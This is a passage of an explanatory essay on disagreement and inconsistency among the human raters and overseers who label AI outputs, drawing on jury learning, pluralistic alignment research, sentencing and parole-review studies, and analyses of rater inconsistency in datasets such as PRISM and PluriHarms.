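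Jury learning's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. A version that knew only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. The standard classifier did worst for Black raters, where its average error was 1.12 points. Jury learning reduced that to 0.65.

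Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. These juries reversed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had also divided the original raters. But this comparison changes both the jurors and the prediction method. When the researchers predicted the average score of the ten people who had actually rated a comment, jury learning was off by 0.27 and the standard classifier by 0.41. Some of the reversals may therefore come from better predictions rather than the choice of jurors. Running jury learning with the dataset's original mix of raters would show how many.

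The jurors never meet, and the system predicts their votes without asking them. Most had rated only about 20 comments, so the predictions may misrepresent their views. Gordon and colleagues also concede that a moderator who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a company could blame the jury for decisions that are its own responsibility. Their best defence is that every classifier already has a jury, made up of the people who labelled its data. In this dataset that jury was 74% white, though nobody had chosen that makeup.

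A developer could use the same method to audit human oversight. If an AI answer passes review with one plausible panel of raters and fails with another, the developer learns that the outcome depends on which raters review it.

### Learning the whole range of judgments

Jury learning still produces a single verdict, which a chatbot often doesn't need. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey attempts to build models that represent differences in what people want. They distinguish three aims, using the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets:

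- Under Overton pluralism, the model sets out the range of positions that people actually hold, such as expanding the scheme, expanding it with exemptions or leaving things alone.
- Under steerable pluralism, the model takes a particular perspective on request. If the user asks it to put people with limited mobility first, it follows that priority faithfully.
- Under distributional pluralism, the model's answers match the population's. If half of the residents want a broad expansion, the model should give that answer half of the time.

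Jury learning is closest to the steerable kind. For the distributional kind, a developer must specify which population the model should match, and a good overall match can hide serious mistakes. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% prefer option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups correctly predicts 50% overall but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. An AI auditor could also reproduce the overall spread of a team's ratings without accurately predicting any member's ratings.

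Soft labels are a simple way to keep disagreement in the training data. If two of three raters choose "hate speech" and one chooses "offensive", the model is trained on a label that is two-thirds "hate speech" and one-third "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues compared a model trained on soft labels with an ordinary model and with one that learned to imitate 106 raters separately. The ordinary model was right on about 80% of the undisputed posts and 58% of the disputed ones. Soft labels made almost no difference, and imitating individual raters reduced accuracy on the disputed posts to 55%.

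Muhumuza and colleagues infer that developers must change how they collect labels, because better training can't recover what the majority vote discards. The result gives this weaker support than it seems to, because accuracy here means matching the majority's label, so a model that had learned the minority's view perfectly would have scored as wrong. The researchers also averaged the 106 imitated raters into one answer, which, as they acknowledge, can remove the minority's view again. Imitating individuals did lower the model's average confidence in its mistakes about hate and offence, to 50%, compared with 71% for the ordinary model. A model that has low confidence on contested posts can pass them to a person.

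They mainly propose replacing the choice between "hate speech" and "offensive" with a scale, perhaps from 1 to 5. The three psychiatrists who scored mental health answers used such a scale and still disagreed badly.

Other researchers try to predict where people will disagree. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a moderate correlation between the spread of ratings a model predicted from the text alone and the actual spread. Models often underestimated the disagreement on items where raters took opposite sides. An AI auditor that predicts consensus on such an item will treat the smaller camp as outliers. The paper suggests assigning more raters to the items most likely to divide them.

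Describing raters by their values may work better than describing them by age or race. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) used a language model to write a summary of each person's values from their past ratings. These summaries contained more information about how people would rate than demographic details did, and kept at least 70% of the useful information in the past ratings. This fits Gordon and colleagues' finding that knowing the individual helped more than knowing the group.

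Minority views are nevertheless the hardest to learn. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) used 46 datasets to test 15 algorithms that predict individual raters' scores. These methods are supposed to protect dissenters, but the more often a rater disagreed with others, the worse the predictions for that rater. The number of ratings the person had supplied made no significant difference. A less troubling explanation is that some of these raters were answering carelessly. Random answers disagree with everyone's, and no algorithm can predict them.

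### Rules, standards and discretion

Lawyers have long debated a similar problem in choosing between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what people must do, while a standard, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves someone to decide later what it required in the circumstances. People who favour rules say that they are predictable and easy to apply, and that they leave officials less room for favouritism. People who favour standards reply that every rule covers some cases it shouldn't and misses others it should cover, because nobody can foresee everything when writing it. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that a rule takes more effort to write than a standard but less to apply, so it is more likely to be worth writing when the same question comes up thousands of times.

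Two American railway cases show what a rule can miss. In 1927 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that a driver who can't otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out of his vehicle. Seven years later the Court heard the case of a truck driver who couldn't see the tracks past parked railway cars. Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out to look might be useless or dangerous, since a train could arrive while the driver walked back to his truck. The Court limited Holmes's rule and left the question of reasonable care to the jury.

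Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, see the same danger in guides for raters. They accept that disagreement is error in a task like counting how often a name appears in a document. But people have to draw on their own experience to identify sexist or political language, and a definition strict enough to make them agree may no longer describe what anyone means by the word. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who wanted high agreement about violence on television. The researchers got it, and would have scored well in a noise audit, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

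Replacing discretion with an algorithm doesn't remove values from a decision. Dasha Pruss (2021) points out that claims about the objectivity of sentencing algorithms face the same criticisms as the old ideal of value-free science.

The argument from discretion is incomplete, however, because the judges in the sentencing studies differed even when they had the same facts. To defend such differences, supporters of discretion must show that one person noticed something relevant that the other missed. For example, an AI agent might ask to restart a server, and one overseer might approve while another refuses because she knows that payroll runs that night. Her refusal is valuable because, once she explains it, the company can add the payroll run to its instructions. If the auditor had persuaded her to decide as her colleagues usually do, nobody would have learned that the instructions left it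 out.

### Epistemic free-riding

Several legal scholars have suggested that machine learning could make sentencing more consistent by predicting judges' decisions instead of offenders' behaviour. The system would show a judge the sentence other judges would typically give in a similar case, and she could move her own sentence towards it. Andrei Poama, in *AI-assisted Penal Sentencing*, argues that this would gradually destroy the information the system depends on. He calls the problem epistemic free-riding, because judges would benefit from other people's thinking without contributing their own.

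Poama (2024), in *SAILS Lunch Time Seminar*, starts with a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet. If the members of a group share a goal, judge independently, and are each right more than half of the time, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 people is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 people about 98% of the time. This gives every judge who understands the theorem a good reason to follow the system's prediction. But as more judges follow it, the new sentences that feed the system are no longer independent judgments, and the theorem stops applying. Poama adds that this problem is harder to address than the better-known habit of trusting machines too much. He considers three institutional remedies and finds none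 that is both feasible and desirable for courts.

Poama builds on *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*, in which the philosophers List and Pettit (2003) show how quickly independence can disappear. In one example, people vote in turn by a show of hands, so each can see the earlier votes. The first two or three vote as they think, and everyone after them follows the majority so far. If each person alone would be right 60% of the time, the group is right about 65% of the time, however many people vote. A hundred votes can look like overwhelming support even though only two or three people used their own judgment. In another example, six of ten people privately have the right answer, but the group can end up with a large majority for either side, depending on who votes first.

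They also describe a harmless version, in which everyone states a judgment before anyone changes it. People can then all switch to the majority's view without making the group less reliable, because each person has already contributed. They lose only the knowledge of whether the vote was close. The damage in the first example therefore comes from copying before judging. A court could ask each judge to record a provisional sentence before seeing the prediction, and train the system only on those sentences. However, a judge who is about to see what her colleagues would do has less reason to think hard beforehand.

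Judges can escape the worst of Poama's objection by consulting the system only occasionally, and even frequent consultation only delays the effect of a change in their opinion. Suppose a system predicts each year's sentence for a certain crime from the previous year's average, which starts at ten years, and judges come to believe that the crime deserves five. If they copy the prediction in 80% of cases and decide for themselves in the rest, the prediction falls to nine years after one year and is still above seven and a half after three. If they copy it in only 20% of cases, it falls to six after one year and almost to five after three. It stays at ten only if they copy it every time.

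This escape works only if the system has a record of which decisions people made without it, and if people sometimes decide hard cases alone. Without that record, it would count copies of its own predictions as evidence. The second condition is less likely to hold, because judges would naturally look up the hard cases and decide the easy ones themselves. Independent judgments would then be scarcest where the prediction matters most. One solution is to withhold the prediction in a random tenth of cases. A court would struggle to justify this to the defendants in those cases, whose outcomes would still depend on chance. A company that collects ratings of AI answers could do it easily, so the objection is less serious for raters than for judges.

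It may also overestimate people's willingness to follow others. List and Pettit think that many of us, when outvoted, would sooner lower our opinion of our colleagues' competence than defer to them. They call this a happy flaw. Pruss interviewed judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new tool for assessing the risk of reoffending and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it, mainly for organisational reasons. But that tool predicted offenders' behaviour, and judges might take a prediction about their peers more seriously.

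Poama's argument doesn't assume that disagreement reflects legitimate values. Condorcet's theorem assumes a shared goal, but the federal judges interviewed in 1979 disagreed about the purpose of many sentences. The objection has the most force for people who think there is a right answer. Even if every difference between judges is a mistake, an auditor needs judges who decide independently.

### When a difference deserves protection

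The usual objection to perspectivism is that most raters are tired or working from vague instructions, not expressing a philosophy. Some ratings reflect no settled view. Kraus and Kroll want to preserve disagreement on subjective questions, but they reject the idea that every label is equally valid, because any set of labels contains some mistakes.

Oesterling and colleagues offer the most useful way to tell the causes of disagreement apart. A language model tags each conversation with plain descriptions, such as "user: asks for advice". A simple program then finds short rules that reproduce one rater's labels, for example that a conversation is unsafe if two particular descriptions both apply. The researchers compare these rules with those that reproduce safety experts' labels. To test the method, they told one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the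 rules revealed this difference.

Some human raters in DICES marked a conversation as unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. These raters had misunderstood the task, which was to judge the reply, and a developer should correct them. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had called such replies safe, but the policy didn't clearly say so, so the remedy is to rewrite the policy. Only differences in values call for a debate about whose view should count.

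The last two causes are hard to separate. Oesterling and colleagues mention a principle that tells a model to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The principle is vague, but making it precise requires choosing between rival ideas of equality. A developer who describes this as clarifying the instructions may not notice that they are also making a political choice.

Anyone who wants to protect a particular disagreement should therefore have to show that it is stable and has reasons behind it. A disagreement is stable if it would reappear when the same person judged the case again. Stability isn't enough, because a rater who has misunderstood the task will make the same mistake every time. A stated reason isn't enough either, because people often explain their decisions inaccurately after the fact. The reason should also predict the rater's decisions in other cases. Oesterling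 and colleagues tested this with AI raters by rewriting texts to remove whatever had made them unsafe under the raters' rules. In most cases, the raters' new labels matched the ones expected under those rules.

The three psychiatrists come close to meeting this standard. In interviews, Rater A said the first question was always whether an answer could hurt someone, Rater B looked for answers that would lead a person to seek help, and Rater C stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues report that Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, which is far too regular to be a series of slips. A researcher could easily test Rater C's standard for boundaries by adding an explicit reminder that the user is talking to an AI and not a professional. The reminder should raise Rater C's scores for the same answers and leave Rater A's roughly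 where they were.

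## The case for flagging unusual decisions for human review

A developer who wants to correct careless decisions without erasing considered ones has to look at decisions one by one, and few organisations can review them all. Supporters of the third view propose that people make the first decision without advice, and that a model then find the decisions that depart furthest from what the group usually does. Other people would then review those decisions and could leave them unchanged. The most detailed proposals concern American courts and parole boards, which make far more decisions than anyone can check.

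### Ranking decisions by likely disagreement

Every appeal system has to choose which decisions to review. Copus (2020), in *Statistical Precedent*, reports that US federal appeals courts now rehear 0.19% of their cases before a larger bench, down from 1.5% in 1964. Courts screen cases through filing fees, which favour people with money, and through quick assessments by staff, who also make mistakes. Laqueur and Copus (2020), in *Machines Finding Injustice*, propose screening cases with a model that predicts the court's own decisions.

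Laqueur and Copus count a decision as wrong if most of the court's judges would think it wrong, so nobody has to know the right answer to identify an error. Ideally, every judge would vote on every case many times, in the morning and in the afternoon, after her football team had won and after it had lost, and the total vote would decide the case. No court could do this, so Laqueur and Copus estimate the result from past cases. They let their model use anything in the record that helps predict the ruling, except facts unrelated to the merits, such as the judge's identity, the time of day and the rulings just before. If the model used the judge's identity, it would predict harsh rulings from a very harsh judge, and those rulings would look normal. Without this information, its prediction averages over harsh and lenient judges and over their good and bad days.

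The court then gives each decision a score:

degree of error = |actual ruling − predicted chance of a favourable ruling|

A favourable ruling counts as 1 and an unfavourable one as 0. If the model gives an asylum seeker a 95% chance of success and the judge refuses asylum, the degree of error is 0.95, which Laqueur and Copus read as an estimate that 95% of judges would disagree with the refusal. If the judge grants asylum, the degree of error is 0.05. Reviewers start with the cases that have the highest degree of error. The table shows the degree of error for three types of case that Laqueur and Copus use as examples.

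| Type of case | Favourable rulings | Score if favourable | Score if unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Y | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Z | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In a hypothetical court with 1,000 cases each of types X, Y and Z, luck alone explains why similar cases end differently. If a second judge had decided each case independently, the outcome would have changed in 18% of the X and Y cases and 50% of the Z cases, or 29% overall. If reviewers reverse the 100 unfavourable rulings in X cases and the 100 favourable ones in Y cases, the overall figure falls to 17%, although they review fewer than 7% of the decisions.

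All of the remaining inconsistency is in the Z cases, where no ruling can score above 0.50, so this method can't do much about the cases that divide people most. Copus suggests using them to find questions that existing law doesn't settle. When a prediction is close to 50%, the court should consider publishing an opinion that settles the question. A developer could likewise rewrite the scoring guide when a group of AI answers is evenly divided.

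Laqueur and Copus's reading of the score depends on the demanding assumption that the records contain everything that mattered to the decision. The model averages over cases that look alike in the records, and only under that assumption does the average measure how many colleagues would disagree. Suppose that one in ten people with type X cases made a threat in court that the data leave out, and that any judge would rule against those people and in favor of the rest. The model would give each ruling against them a score of 0.90, although no colleague would disagree with it. A person would have to read the file to learn about the threat.

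The benefit also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Laqueur and Copus point out that if a court could send only errors to review, the reviewers could correct half of them by flipping coins. More generally, when reviewers decide each case afresh, they reduce errors only if their own error rate is lower than the share of errors among the decisions they receive. For example, reviewers who are wrong 20% of the time would cut the error rate in a flagged batch from 40% to 20%, but would raise it from 5% to 20% in an ordinary batch.

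### Due process, secrecy and gaming

Some American judges already consult algorithms that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, and these tools have attracted much criticism. A defendant named Loomis argued that a Wisconsin court had violated his right to due process by relying on COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose maker keeps the formula secret. He said he couldn't check the score's accuracy and that his sentence wasn't based on his individual circumstances. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016.

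Laqueur and Copus think their proposal largely avoids such objections because the algorithm does not decide anyone's case. It affects only who gets a second hearing, a question courts have never examined in full because that would require a complete appeal for everyone. Laqueur and Copus would also make the model public. One reason to keep a risk score secret is that people who understood it could change their answers to appear safer. But someone who fools a screening model gains only a review, which they would probably lose if their case were weak.

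Predicting decisions also avoids two problems with the data behind risk scores. A parole board can only find out whether a prisoner reoffends if it releases him, and arrest records reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. A court, by contrast, has a record of how it decided every case.

These replies work best for people who have lost. A person who has won an unusual ruling could lose it on review, so they have a reason to make the case look ordinary. Decision-makers could exploit a public model too. A judge who ran a case through it before ruling would know which outcome was likely to attract a review, and might choose the other one to avoid it. She would then be following her colleagues' past decisions, which is the copying that Poama fears. Publishing the model is therefore safer when decision-makers can't consult it before they decide.

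### Parole hearings in California

*The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to California parole hearings for prisoners serving life sentences. A commissioner and a deputy question each candidate about the crime, conduct in prison and plans for release, and decide whether release would pose an unreasonable risk to public safety. The regulations list fifteen factors, and some are vague, such as whether the crime showed "an exceptionally callous disregard for human suffering". Bell and colleagues observe that most hearing transcripts run to 100–150 pages, so nobody can easily tell whether a candidate the board turned down differs from hundreds it released.

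The existing review system mainly covers mistaken grants of parole. According to Bell and colleagues, the governor's office reviews every decision to grant parole but only a small fraction of denials. Courts can overturn a denial only if the record contains no evidence that the candidate is dangerous, and a candidate who is denied may wait three to fifteen years for the next hearing.

Reviewing only one kind of decision can turn noise into bias. Suppose commissioners wrongly release 100 people and wrongly keep 100 in prison, and the governor's office catches 80 of the wrong releases and none of the wrong denials. Errors fall from 200 to 120, but 100 of the remaining errors keep someone in prison. The same would happen at a company that double-checked every AI action its overseers approved and none that they blocked. Reviewers would catch harmful actions but miss the overseers' excessive caution.

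Bell and colleagues divide their approach into reconnaissance, which looks for patterns across all decisions, and reconsideration, which flags individual ones. For reconnaissance, software reads the transcripts and extracts about fifty facts from each, such as the crime, the years served and the date of the last disciplinary write-up. Commissioners could fill in a form instead, but their descriptions may depend on what they decided. In one case, a commissioner who denied parole recorded that the candidate disputed part of the offence. The candidate's account was the same at a later hearing, but a different commissioner granted parole and recorded no dispute.

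To find decisions worth reconsidering, the software can compare a case with its nearest neighbours, the past cases whose recorded facts are most similar. If the board released nearly all of the neighbours, a denial stands out. Bell and colleagues imagine a group of candidates who have served over 25 years, finished more than 15 rehabilitation programmes and gone five years without a write-up. If the board releases 90% of them, the software flags the other 10% for a second look. A denial becomes final only after 120 days, so there is time to review it first.

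This method lets a reviewer read the neighbouring cases and judge whether they are really alike, which a score from 0 to 1 doesn't allow. But someone still has to decide what makes cases similar, for instance whether two more years in prison count for as much as one more write-up. The data may not settle such questions. Bell and colleagues built two models that predicted parole decisions about equally well. One started with whether a psychologist had rated the candidate as low risk, and the other with write-ups in the past five years. Either could give a reviewer a plausible but mistaken account of how commissioners reason.

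### What became of the two proposals

Neither proposal appears to have gone into regular use. When the Recon researchers published their article, their nearest-neighbour prototype used 426 hand-coded transcripts, and they were still developing the software to extract facts from about 35,000. An organisation that controls the data can also influence an audit well before anyone chooses a model. The researchers had spent about nine months in negotiations that led to a lawsuit over data on candidates' race, which they won with representation from EFF, a digital rights group. During their dealings with the parole board, an official asked them to drop a researcher who had earlier found evidence of racial disparity and suggested replacing her with the board's own lawyer, but they refused.

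Hong (2023) completed much of the reconnaissance in *Project Recon*, which analysed 35,105 hearings held between 2007 and 2019. She used software to extract facts from the transcripts and left out those it couldn't extract reliably. To test whether commissioners differed by more than chance, she had a computer randomly reassign each prison's hearings in each year among the commissioners who had worked there. Repeating this 10,000 times gave a range of grant rates that each commissioner might have had by chance. The actual rates of 14 of the 52 commissioners fell outside their range. This is good evidence of level noise, provided that the prison's schedule for the year didn't send particular kinds of candidate to particular commissioners.

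Reconsidering flagged denials was still only a plan, so Hong's results can't show how often reviewers would overturn them, which is what a parole board would most need to know before adopting the method. Her data covered 15,852 people, several thousand of whom were still in prison, and she ended by calling for an ongoing system to review denials. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Using Machine Learning to Analyze Equity in Parole-Release Decisions* describes a $75,000 grant to Bell and other colleagues to study how the board decides, using California transcripts from 2007 to the present.

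Laqueur and Copus's idea also began with California parole. Copus had tried combining commissioners' past decisions into a simulated collective judgment in his dissertation, *Machine Learning and the Reliability of Adjudication*. He and Laqueur later used a different standard to study New York's parole board, and the results are relevant to the main objection to their proposal.

### Shared prejudice and lone reformers

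A model of past decisions can recognise only unusual decisions, so it can't detect a prejudice that most decision-makers share. Suppose a parole board releases 90% of white candidates with a certain record but only 60% of Black candidates with the same record. Denying parole to one of these white candidates gives a degree of error of 0.90, while denying it to one of the Black candidates gives only 0.60. If reviewers have time only for cases above 0.80, they will never see the Black candidate's case, even though the board treats Black candidates worse. Leaving race out of the model may not help, because other facts in the record can act as proxies for it.

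Bell and colleagues describe how this could get worse. They want their software to learn from the reviewers by flagging more of the kinds of case that reviewers have reversed. If it flags few denials of Black candidates, reviewers will reverse few of them, and it will learn to flag even fewer.

This is why they insist on combining reconsideration with reconnaissance. If reconnaissance shows that race affects decisions, the researchers can change the rule for flagging. For example, for each Black candidate the board has turned down, the software could predict the decision for a candidate of another race with the same record, and flag the case if the prediction changes to release. In the example above, the Black candidate's denial would then score 0.90. This is a convincing answer to a prejudice that someone has thought to look for and that shows up in the data. It doesn't work for facts that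 nobody extracted, so Bell and colleagues would also consult commissioners, prisoners, lawyers and the public about which facts to include, and publish the list along with the suggestions they rejected.

They also propose comparing the flagged cases with a random sample. If reviewers reverse more of the random cases, the software needs adjusting. This test takes little effort and is a useful way to check whether flags point to decisions reviewers would change. But reviewers who share the board's prejudice would uphold prejudiced decisions in both groups, so the comparison would not reveal the prejudice.

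Comparing groups also doesn't reveal an error that affects everyone equally. In their New York study, Laqueur and Copus compared the parole board's decisions with predictions of who would be arrested after release. They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate, either for all crimes or for violent felonies. If that is right, the board often denied parole to low-risk prisoners, and a model trained on its decisions would have treated those denials as normal and flagged many of the releases instead. Exposing the mistake requires an outside measure. Arrests after release provide an imperfect one for parole, but nothing comparable exists for whether a joke is offensive.

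The reformer has the opposite problem. Suppose a commissioner thinks that people who committed their crimes as teenagers deserve another chance, but her board releases only 10% of them. Each time she grants one of them parole, her decision scores about 0.90 and goes to reviewers who mostly disagree with her.

Laqueur and Copus reply that people still make every decision, so the model changes as they do. The model is trained on first decisions, including any that reviewers later reverse, so the reformer's grants count as evidence of what the board thinks. If half of the commissioners come to agree with her, the predicted chance of a grant will rise to about 50% and her decisions will no longer stand out. The algorithm therefore would not freeze the law in place, as long as the developer keeps training it on recent decisions. But the first reformer may still face years of reversals and may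 stop trying.

Laqueur and Copus accept this drawback. They say that minority views of what counts as an error matter to the progress of justice, but that appeals exist to enforce the consensus. They say they want to help courts pursue the courts' own idea of justice. This is reasonable for a court with one body of law to apply, but less so for a developer who collects ratings of offensive language, because the raters' consensus may itself be in dispute.

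### An illustration with a harm rating

This example uses invented figures to show how the procedure might work for AI oversight. A developer employs 40 people to label a chatbot's answers as harmful or safe, with one person per answer. An AI auditor learns from their past labels. It sees the user's last message and the chatbot's answer, but not who labelled the answer, when, or what they had labelled just before.

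In one conversation, a user asks how many painkiller tablets are dangerous. The chatbot gives the maximum daily dose and advises anyone who has taken more to call a doctor. The auditor predicts that 8% of the raters would call this answer harmful. The rater who saw it did call it harmful, so the label's degree of error is 0.92. This puts it among the 100 highest scores of the week, which is as many as the developer can afford to review. (A ranking always produces 100 cases, even in a week with hardly any mistakes.)

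The developer sends the answer to a second rater, who sees the whole conversation, as the first rater did, but not the first label or the auditor's prediction. She also isn't told why she received the answer. If she knew that the auditor had flagged an unusual label, she could work out that the first rater had probably chosen "harmful", and she might choose "safe" because most people would. If her queue contained only flagged answers, she could guess why she had received them, so the developer mixes in 100 answers picked at random.

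Suppose that half of the 100 flagged labels are slips, and that in the other half the first rater noticed something real that the auditor couldn't see. In the painkiller conversation, for example, the user had written earlier that she couldn't go on. If second raters notice such things 90% of the time, they will confirm 45 of the 50 sound labels. They will also confirm four of the slips, because about 8% of raters would call those answers harmful. In total they will confirm 49 labels, 45 of them sound, and disagree with 51, 46 of them slips.

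One independent opinion therefore separates the two groups well, but a developer who replaced the first label with the second would erase five good warnings along with the 46 slips. A third person should settle the 51 disagreements after reading both raters' reasons. The confirmed labels are also useful, because they show the developer that the auditor needs to see earlier messages. The random answers provide the comparison that Bell and colleagues recommend. If second raters disagree with only 10 of those 100 labels, the flags are clearly better than chance at finding disputed labels, but if they disagree with 45, picking answers at random would work almost as well.

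Hiding the reason for a review doesn't protect a minority view, however. Suppose a chatbot makes a joke about wheelchair users that 10% of raters would call harmful, and the rater who labels it harmful uses a wheelchair. The auditor flags her label, and a second rater from the same team will probably call the joke safe. If her labels on such jokes keep getting flagged, the developer should ask for her reasons and decide on a policy for them. Reversing her labels one at a time would in effect set that policy without any discussion.

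## How inconsistent the people who supervise AI are

Which of the three views is right depends partly on why overseers disagree. If most of the variation comes from careless mistakes, a developer loses little by reducing it, but if it reflects settled values, reducing it means overruling people. The variation may also come from neither, because a rater who has to enter a score may not have an opinion. There is less evidence about people who oversee AI than about judges and pathologists, mainly because developers rarely ask the same person to rate the same thing twice.

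### Scoring the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in two public datasets. In PRISM, people chat with language models and score the answers out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people score requests to an AI from 0 to 100 for harm. The researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. They kept pairs of prompts rated by the same person if the similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM, or at least 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

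By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The researchers set the threshold at 15 points because that is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores for similar prompts. But if those differences follow a bell curve, a threshold set this way marks about a third of pairs as inconsistent however careful the raters are. The percentages are therefore less informative than the size of the gap, which is large on a 100-point scale.

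The percentages also include differences that raters had good reason for. The search compared only prompts, and people in PRISM often score several models' answers to the same message. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the answers were different, so the person may have liked one better. A broader search of 43,933 PRISM pairs found that 54.9% were inconsistent, but it probably has the same problem. That share was about the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones, which suggests that something other than the prompts caused most of the differences.

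The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four pairs, the prompts differed in a way that ought to affect the score. For example, one prompt asked for a description of children tormenting a cat, and the other asked for a longer and more graphic version. In about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the rater scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought a rater should.

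The other three pairs provide better evidence, because each asks for the same thing in different words. Raters' scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. Gaps of more than 30 points were rare (5%) for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but common (24%) for two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored the reactor requests 100 and 0. The average score also fell from 79.6 for one wording to 64.7 for the other, so the wording moved the raters as a group, and averaging their scores would not remove the effect. (One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. The lower-scoring request talks about maximising power output, which some raters may have found less sinister.)

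### Ratings that express no preference

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which the same person had scored the same model's identical answer to the same prompt twice. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted these cases by the probable cause of the difference.

| Probable cause | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 25 (57%) | A correct answer about burying a geocache | 89 and 15 |
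| Preference formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Faulty measurement | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63 and 85 |

The person who scored a routine greeting at 10, 50 and 100 falls into the first group. The idea behind this group comes from Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people asked the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers. On this account, they had no opinion but answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Raters are under similar pressure because the form requires a number. A score given for that reason doesn't express a value, and it isn't quite an error, because the rater made no judgment that could be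 wrong.

Preferences formed on the spot contain some information. A neutral answer about Kanye West can seem balanced on one day and evasive on another, and both reactions are reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can defend treating someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time as weakly preferring A. They object when the choice depends on something a model shouldn't learn from, such as the order of the answers.

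The proportions in the table are only a rough guide. There are few cases, and the researchers selected them for being inconsistent, so they can't show how often people in general rate without a preference. The researchers also relied on their own judgment to classify the cases, including whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They cite as support that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were non-attitudes, the technical term for the first group, but this follows almost automatically from how they classified the cases.

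Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that the raters weren't paying attention. They say inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. Their argument is more convincing for the reactor requests than for the greetings, which give raters nothing to judge and so little reason to concentrate.

Random answers have the same effect on a reward model whichever explanation is right. If a fifth of raters choose at random and the rest prefer A to B by 75% to 25%, the gap between the rewards for A and B shrinks from 1.1 to 0.85. The remedy, however, depends on the explanation. A developer might replace an inattentive rater, but if people have no preference about greetings, the developer should stop asking about them or let raters answer "unsure".

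Other commentators object that the field already has the tools it needs, such as algorithms that estimate each rater's reliability. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that extra parameters can't separate a rating that contains no information from one that depends on how the question was worded. They concede that nobody knows whether these problems are common enough to affect the finished model.

Consistency checks also can't detect when raters interpret the same question differently. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, their disagreement looks like a difference in preferences.

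### Removing inconsistent raters

The most striking figure in the paper is that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. It rests on a different measure from the 15-point gap. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the person's scores

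A ratio near 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within the theme as they do in general. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median. The half with lower ratios, who were more consistent, scored harm 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters and took the majority's verdict, with 50 as the dividing line between harmful and safe. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. PluriHarms contains 150 prompts, so the 18.6% figure seems to combine both sets of reversals. Keeping only the more consistent half reversed the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

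These reversals don't show that the removed raters were unreliable. The ratio compares a person's scores for different prompts, and two prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm. Someone who gives 10 to a question about gun laws and 95 to a request for bomb-making instructions gets a higher ratio than someone who gives 90 to everything about weapons, but may well be the better judge. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable judgments lean towards permissiveness. Strict people may instead be reacting to the theme of a request, and lenient people to its details. Removing the lenient half would then replace one view of harm with another, as perspectivists fear.

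The researchers left open whether removing such raters or giving them less weight would improve a reward model. They found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted the ratio, so a developer couldn't use those traits to screen raters before hiring them.

### Disagreement about common sense

People disagree about whether a sentence makes sense, and differences in their values can't explain much of that disagreement. Kejriwal and colleagues asked online workers to label 2,000 short sentences, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple", as plausible or implausible. Five people labelled each sentence. They were unanimous on 1,249 sentences, split four to one on 497 and three to two on 254. These counts imply that two people who labelled the same sentence disagreed about 18% of the time.

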